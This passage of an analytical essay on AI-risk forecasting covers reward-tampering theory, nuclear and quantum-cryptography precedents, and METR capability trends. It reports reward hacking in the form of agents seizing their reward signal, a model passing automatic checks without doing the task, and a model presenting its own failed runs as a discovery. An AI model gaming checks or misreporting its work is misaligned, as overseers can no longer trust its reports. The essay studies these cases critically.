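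Suppose people reward the agent by pressing a button when it does well. The agent maximises the signal it receives, and good work is only one way to produce that signal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of advanced agent would take control of the signal directly. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare them to rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains, and kept pressing it instead of eating. Daniel Dewey concluded that an agent that depends on human users for its rewards will try to replace those users with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably.

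The same models led to proposed remedies. Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid the problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and judges outcomes by its own model of the world instead of by an incoming signal. Similarly, most people avoid addictive drugs because they can foresee that addiction would change them in ways they do not want now. Dewey proposed agents that treat human preferences as unknown and learn them from evidence, although the designers must first decide what counts as evidence.

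Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that this stretches Drexler's definition and that their models may never lead to a useful design. Their proofs also show something different from a rocket calculation, which shows that people could build something. The proofs show how an agent would behave if it really maximised its reward. AIXI's goal can be read off its equations, but nobody can read a goal off one of today's AI systems in that way. The proofs therefore give a reason to test whether a trained system will tamper with its reward, but they don't establish that it will.

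### The designs that history forgot

Muehlhauser and Hibbard list spaceflight, nanotechnology and Alan Turing's account of computers as past successes of exploratory engineering. They credit the method with creating the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the programme that Drexler says shut out his proposal. They also cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued in 1959 that known physics would let someone write the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area. This was a success for Feynman, but it is weak evidence about whether Drexler's factories would work.

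Sceptics say that anyone can assemble such a list after the fact. Epoch AI concedes that it chose its own examples to illustrate its argument, and says the picture "might look far less rosy" if people could see all the failed attempts. It is easy to find someone who described a successful technology early, but a policymaker needs to know how many of the designs that looked sound on paper eventually worked. Two successes would be impressive out of four designs as careful as Tsiolkovsky's and Clarke's, but not out of two hundred.

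Many failed ideas go unrecorded. Sloop tells how Tsiolkovsky, at sixteen, thought that centrifugal force could launch a spacecraft, and was so excited that he walked around Moscow all night. By morning he had seen the flaw. Hermann Oberth, another rocket pioneer, considered and rejected a giant wheel and a magnet that would pull a vehicle along an icy tunnel. These cases count slightly in the method's favour, since both men used known physics to reject bad ideas with little effort, before anyone published them.

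Claims without a date cause a further problem. A claim that something is possible can be confirmed in any year but can never miss a deadline, so the list of successes can only grow. Drexler's factories have remained unbuilt since 1986, which is still a shorter gap than the one between Tsiolkovsky's work and the first orbital flight. Proof that the necessary reactions cannot work would count against the factories, but another decade of slow progress would not.

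Researchers could estimate the success rate more fairly by choosing the designs before looking at the results. For example, they could take every engineering proposal that the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published before 1957 and have engineers who did not know the outcomes grade how far each relied on tested physics and how much margin it left. If the designs with the best grades had usually worked, Epoch AI would have evidence for its method that did not depend on famous names. Researchers could also use the dates to measure how long it took for the successful designs to be built.

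## The atomic bomb and quantum codebreaking: policy made before the machine existed

Governments have at least twice made expensive policy for a machine that existed only in calculations. In the early 1940s, Britain and the United States set out to build an atomic bomb before anyone had enough of the right kind of uranium to test one. More recently, governments have begun replacing much of the encryption that protects the internet because a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have built, could break it. In both cases, scientists did a kind of exploratory engineering, and officials had to decide how much to commit based on the result.

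### From "moonshine" to fission

By 1933 physicists could turn one element into another by firing particles at the nucleus, the tiny core of the atom. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, reviewed this work at a meeting in Leicester that September. He dismissed hopes of getting power from it as "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*. He was right about the methods of the day, because almost every particle missed and an accelerator therefore used far more energy than its few hits released. But in the same talk he predicted that the neutron, discovered a year earlier, would become a powerful research tool.

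Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was walking through London that autumn, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work, as he recalls in *England 1933*. If a neutron split a nucleus and released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, whose neutrons could split four, and so on. About 81 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

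Szilard now knew that he needed an element whose nuclei release more neutrons than they absorb, but not whether one existed. He patented the idea in 1934, although parts of the patent were wrong, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). His experiments on one candidate, indium, failed. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes giving up and writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. The letter was dated 21 December 1938, so an official who consulted Szilard, the idea's main advocate, that Christmas would have heard that it did not work. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron (fission). Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

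### A ten per cent chance

Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if it released enough neutrons, and nobody had yet measured how many it released. Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to talk to Enrico Fermi, who had also thought of the possibility. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

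Szilard recalls that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the exchange in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of their book about AI. The exchange is more useful as a story about decisions than about forecasting. Fermi's 10% may have been a sensible estimate on the evidence he had, since things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. The two men could have agreed on the number and still disagreed about what to do.

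An experiment soon settled the physics. Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon. Fermi's group and a French team also found them. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, puts the number at about two for each neutron absorbed. Such a cheap experiment was worth doing even at a 10% chance. A bomb programme would have been much harder to justify, and Szilard did not get one. The US Navy told him it could hardly fund such research but would like to hear about any interesting results. A letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Albert Einstein signed, led to a government committee that October.

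Szilard had less success with secrecy. He urged the other groups to hold back their results, but the French published theirs, and Columbia then decided to publish too. Three groups had made the same discovery within weeks, so one group's silence would not have gained much time.

### A bomb that weighed too little on paper

In early 1940 there still seemed to be good reasons to think a uranium bomb was impossible. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, a form (or isotope) of the element that absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction to spread. Some physicists hoped to solve this by adding water, which slows the neutrons. But a reaction that relied on slow neutrons would burst the bomb's container before releasing much more energy than an ordinary explosive.

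Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, instead considered a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare isotope, in which fast neutrons could cause fission. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, started from the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

λ = 1/(nσ)

Here n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ, the fission cross-section, is the size of the target each nucleus presents. Frisch and Peierls had no measurement of σ for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so they assumed 10^-23 square centimetres, which made λ 2.6 cm. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface. At a certain radius, fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as they escape, and any larger lump will explode. They calculated this critical radius as 0.8λ, or 2.1 cm. A sphere of that size would weigh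 about 600 grams.

The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kg, 77 times as much. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, attributes the error to a cross-section (σ) that was too large. The critical radius is proportional to 1/σ and the mass to the cube of the radius, so a σ four times too large makes the calculated mass 64 times too small.

This error made the bomb look easier to build than it was, whereas the safety margins Drexler recommends would have the opposite effect. The conclusion still held because it required only a critical mass small enough for a factory to produce and an aircraft to carry. It would have failed at 46 tonnes, but 46 kg was small enough for both. By Reed's figures, a typical bomb of the Second World War weighed 500 pounds, or about 227 kg.

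The error had a much larger effect on the timetable. Frisch and Peierls imagined a plant that made 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. Such a plant would take six days to make 600 grams but 15 months to make 46 kg. The uranium bomb was not ready until the summer of 1945, after Germany had surrendered.

Britain still had reason to start early even if the bomb would take longer to build. Frisch and Peierls argued that no practical shelter could protect people from such a bomb, and that the best reply to a German one would be the threat of another. If Britain waited until it knew that Germany had the bomb, it would be too late to start making its own, especially if production was slow. A larger critical mass would also have slowed Germany down, but Frisch and Peierls had no way of knowing how far the Germans had got.

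They also told officials that the critical size was the only uncertainty, explained that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build, and recommended separating a little uranium-235 at once to settle the question. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis "fundamentally sound" despite the error. Before committing to a bomb, the government had a committee of physicists investigate. The committee's final report, in the summer of 1941, strongly influenced the American programme.

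But Germany never came close to building a bomb. A precaution against a German weapon produced the first atomic weapons, and a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union followed. Rabi was right that a 10% chance of death calls for a response, but that probability is not enough to determine whether the response should be secrecy, an experiment or a race.

### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

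Frisch and Peierls had the wrong value for a quantity they knew they needed. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested on Bikini Atoll in 1954, made a different kind of mistake, by leaving out a reaction that mattered. A thermonuclear bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light nuclei. One of its fuels is tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which this bomb made from lithium as it exploded:

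lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

The designers counted on the first reaction and expected the lithium-7 to stay inert. But many neutrons were fast enough to cause the second reaction, which releases another neutron. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that the designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

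Six megatons was correct as a lower bound on the bomb's yield, but it was a bad guide to how far away people needed to be. An ordinary safety margin would not have been enough either, since adding 50% to the expected yield gives only 9 megatons.

Overlooked physics can also make a device fail. In 1939 Szilard and Fermi believed for a while that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb more. Someone who predicts an AI disaster from known physics could likewise miss something that would make it worse or prevent it.

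Some calculations of this kind hold up. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the lithium calculation and not in the atmospheric one.

### Codes that a future computer could break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could break the most common kinds of public-key encryption. One of these, RSA, relies on a large public number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 2,048-bit N in a practical time.

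Shor turned the search for the primes into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to the power of 2, half that length, gives 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest factors they share with 15 are 3 and 5, respectively, which are the two primes. For a 2,048-bit number, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find the length of the pattern. A quantum computer can process a vast number of powers together and make them interfere like waves, so that a measurement is likely to reveal the length.

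Shor's method established what the machine had to do, but estimates of how large it must be have changed a lot. In 2019, Google's Craig Gidney and a colleague estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than one million.

Governments began preparing for quantum codebreaking before a machine capable of it existed. The US standards institute, NIST, asked for replacement algorithms in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. These run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that Shor's method does not solve. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order in June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*,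 says instead that the order moved the whole deadline from 2035 to 2030.

They started so early because a spy can copy encrypted data now and read it years later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting it, as gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a rule. An organisation should act now if

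x + y > z

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y the years it needs to switch, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption.

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to switch to new encryption and expects an attack on its current encryption to become possible in 12. Since 10 + 5 is more than 12, it can't switch in time to protect every record. Records it sends in the first 2 years are safe, because they no longer need to be secret by year 12. But a record it sends in year 4 under the old encryption must stay secret until year 14, and anyone who has copied it can read it from year 12. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish switching within 2 years. If the attack were 20 years away, it could wait 5 years before starting.

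Nobody knows z, and a best guess is not enough to plan by. If the hospital's experts think the attack is probably 20 years away but see a 10% chance that it comes within 12, the hospital may still want to start now, for Rabi's reason. Long-lived equipment raises a similar problem. Some devices check software updates with an algorithm built into the hardware, so a weak algorithm may last as long as the device. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

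Frisch and Peierls had used much the same reasoning, although they had no old secrets to protect. If a response takes longer to prepare than the warning time allows, preparation has to begin before the warning.

### What the AI models found

In 2026 AI gave governments another reason to hurry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that the company's researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. At the end of November the company published research on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's new standards. Otto reports that the company found no practical way to break them but became "somewhat less confident" in their long-term security.

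In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that tests of their unreleased models had separately turned up flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics of the methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the November research and pose no immediate threat to the public.

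They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. This is some evidence that RSA with keys this long remains safe for now.

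On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant algorithms. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". New equipment for national security systems must use them from 1 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse said that nobody should treat it as optional on the grounds that quantum computers may never arrive.

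Preparations for quantum codebreaking therefore also helped against AI codebreaking. Whitehouse estimated that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The cryptographer Matthew Green had said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, since the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). That benefit was partly luck, because the new standards happen not to share the weaknesses. The November research is a reason not to count on such luck again. The NSA also wants systems whose owners can easily replace one algorithm with another.

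Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, as the three groups of physicists did in 1939, so others may make them too. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Frisch and Peierls reasoned the same way about Germany, but the main response now is to fix a weakness, which does much less harm than building a bomb if the feared rival never appears.

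### No critical mass for intelligence

Theory gave officials something definite to watch for in both cases. Frisch and Peierls wrote that less than the critical amount of uranium-235 was "absolutely safe", and they suggested looking for German purchases of uranium. Cryptographers can compare the latest quantum computer with the one Shor's method requires. No comparable theory of intelligence exists, so nobody can calculate how much computing power a superintelligence would need, or the size below which an AI system cannot be dangerous. This supports Newport's complaint that people worry about superintelligence without a mechanism for producing it.

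The best reply is that developers can build AI without such a theory. Nobody was going to make an atomic bomb by accident, so physicists had to understand it first, and their understanding gave governments several years' notice. AI developers can train a more capable model and only then discover what it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI learned about their models' codebreaking abilities by testing the models. The lack of a theory makes a dangerous system harder both to predict and to rule out, and it may remove the early warning that governments had with the bomb.

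This reply supports testing and preparation more strongly than it supports any particular forecast. In January 1939 physicists did not know whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and the sensible next step was to run a $2,000 experiment rather than build a bomb factory. Similar tests on AI are worth doing even for people who think superintelligence unlikely. Their results are harder to generalise, though, because neutrons behave the same way in every piece of uranium, whereas a test of one AI model may reveal little about the next. Finding a problem may also be less useful in AI than in encryption, because organisations with weak encryption can switch to new algorithms, but nobody has a proven method of controlling a superintelligence.

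## Measured capability trends: extending the curve of AI progress

The third step of the argument is trend extrapolation, in which researchers test many AI models in the same way and extend the pattern in the results. The best-known pattern comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### From task lengths to a doubling time

Models soon solve nearly every task in a benchmark, and scores on the old benchmark are not directly comparable with scores on its harder replacement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes a common unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that unit, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

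The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the harder ones, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

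Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a computer marked the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to this decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

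p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. If β is 0.86, o3 should succeed 80% of the time at tasks a fifth as long, or 22 minutes, and 20% of the time at tasks five times as long, or about nine hours. This β is realistic because models' 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizons.

The last step was to plot each model's horizon against its release date. On a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, the points lay close to a straight line, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a margin of error from 166 to 240 days. Among models from 2024 alone, it doubled every 143 days.

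METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do. People often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone, but AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always solved about a third of the tasks near that length and never solved another third.

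The people METR timed were also new to each task. On a few of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight hours.

### Models that outgrow the test

METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January and found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period but only 130.8 days for models since 2023. The new set was soon too easy as well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model found ways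 to pass the automatic checks without doing the task properly.

METR published longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. With the longer tasks, METR can still measure the strongest models, but with less certainty at the top of the scale. The human times there are increasingly estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive.

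Independent checks suggest that the doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then understate how hard those tasks are for an ordinary expert, and the true doubling time would be different.

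Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 26 AI models to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Models passed through this easy stretch before o3, so progress in that period may have looked faster than it was. The easy stretch can't explain the fast doubling since then, because those horizons are all longer than 30 minutes.

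### One extrapolation with two doubling times

Suppose that the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026. After m months, with a doubling time of D months, it will be

H = 40 × 2^(m/D) hours

The table compares the latest doubling time with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025. A working month is 167 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours.

| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
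|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2027 | 400 hours | 130 hours |
| Horizon in November 2028 | 4,100 hours | 430 hours |
| Horizon reaches a working month | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Horizon reaches a working year | mid-2028 | early 2030 |

After two years, the faster trend gives tasks of two working years, and the slower one gives tasks of less than three months. The dates differ much less, with both trends reaching tasks of one working year by early 2030, about 19 months apart. An error in the starting point matters even less. If the starting horizon is 2.3 times too high, every date comes 1.2 doublings later, or between four and eight months. Whether the horizon is 20 hours or 40 therefore hardly affects the forecast, provided that the growth continues.

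The forecast assumes success only half the time, which is not good enough for many jobs or for any plan that one failure would ruin. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that after about two more doublings, models should succeed 80% of the time at tasks they now complete half the time. That would take 14 months at the older rate and seven at the newer one. Much higher reliability is a long way off. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, that is 35 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

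### Two curves that do not use human time

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that scores can keep rising after the older tests become too easy. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

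Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, whose score had risen since Lee's comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record within days. Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point jump equals about four months of progress at that rate. Unlike METR's horizon, the index can place models that are far better than people, but a point on its scale doesn't correspond to anything a model can do.

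FrontierMath, also run by Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When its most difficult part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Tier 4 therefore had little room left to measure further improvement 14 months after its release. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of their release.

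### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues' two trends from early 2025 both proved too slow. Starting from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days gives about 10 hours for September 2026, when researchers were already testing GPT-6 Astra. The faster trend, a doubling every 143 days, gives about 23 hours. METR's figure for Astra is about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the task set has changed since early 2025.

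Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

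Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, expected faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that the 80% time horizon would be three hours by the end of 2026, and models passed that in April. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow. He attributes the underestimates partly to caution. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster growth would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

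Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

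Another forecast also underestimated progress. Researchers measured the longest tasks models could do without first writing out their reasoning, and expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used the same set of tasks and puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

The best-known forecast that overestimated the speed of AI progress is "AI 2027", a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Two of the project's staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company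 would have $38 billion in yearly revenue by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

These results undermine the common charge that extrapolators exaggerate, but they don't justify adjusting every future forecast upward. The misses are not independent, because most of them result from the faster growth since 2024. If that growth had stopped, the same forecasters would all have been too optimistic. They were right, however, that there would be no large effects on national output or employment by now.

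### Whether the scores measure real work

Epoch AI tested how relevant its benchmarks are by trying to automate its own employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failure, since they would have rejected or sent back all of that work.

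Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models. An automatic test of the code would not have caught this mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This 17-point gap is strong evidence that the index doesn't measure something employers care about.

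On 8 November 2026, a reader of the October results pointed to an even lower score on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, but that figure was out of date a day after the reader quoted it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents still fail most of the projects, but the top score has risen steeply in a year, so the low initial score poorly predicted how long agents would stay that far behind professionals.

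METR found a similar weakness in judgment in its latest update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, and welcomed the move to more creative tests. One likely reason is the training method. Developers reward a model for each success, which works well when a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, but badly when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was good.

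The reply is that models' judgment may be weaker than their other abilities but improving just as fast. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as changing conditions and limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but were improving at them about as fast as on the others. However, even METR's messiest tasks in 2025 had answers that a computer could mark, and its new judgment tasks have so far given only a baseline. If the next two or three generations of models still produce no useful test designs while their time horizons keep doubling, the critics' case will be much stronger.

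### How long the growth can last

A curve that levels off looks exponential at first. Suppose the time horizon is heading for some ceiling L along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Its growth rate at any moment is then

r × (1 − h/L)

where r is the rate at the beginning. With a ceiling of 200 hours, growth at today's 40 hours would be only 20% slower than at the start. That is about the size of the error in METR's 2025 doubling time, so the slowdown could go unnoticed until little more than two doublings remained. METR declines to fit such curves for this reason, because tiny differences in the early data imply wildly different ceilings. The smooth line therefore gives little protection against a plateau a few doublings ahead. It gives no sign of one either, and the latest doublings have been faster than the earlier ones.

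Anyone who argues that AI progress will level off needs to give a cause. The philosopher David Thorstad offers several in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a single slow step can hold back a process even when everything else speeds up, and that growth eventually runs into physical limits. Large gains in computing power have also often produced much smaller gains in what programs can do.

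Even if Thorstad is right about all of this, he has not refuted a plain extrapolation. Ideas have presumably been getting harder to find since 2019, and the time horizon has kept doubling because companies have spent more each year on chips and researchers. His argument is a stronger objection to forecasts that rely on AI to sustain progress once that spending stops growing. Kwa and colleagues also say slower growth in computing power is the main thing that could flatten their curve, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect such a slowdown.

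The best evidence on whether AI can make up the difference comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent time in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

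*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people had drawn from the METR report. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thinks the findings clearly bring forward the date when AI can do all of AI research. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on whether better AI supplies more research labour, that labour produces more research even with the same number of chips, and that research makes AI better again. A doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that chips are already the bottleneck, but they could become one later. Thorstad's objection to an intelligence explosion therefore still stands, but it is weaker than before.

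### From ability to effects

A model that can do a job has no effect until people use it for that job, and Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on this delay. They distinguish between the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and the time people take to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned whole buildings around it, which took decades. On this view, AI capabilities can improve quickly while their effects arrive slowly, so society has time to react.

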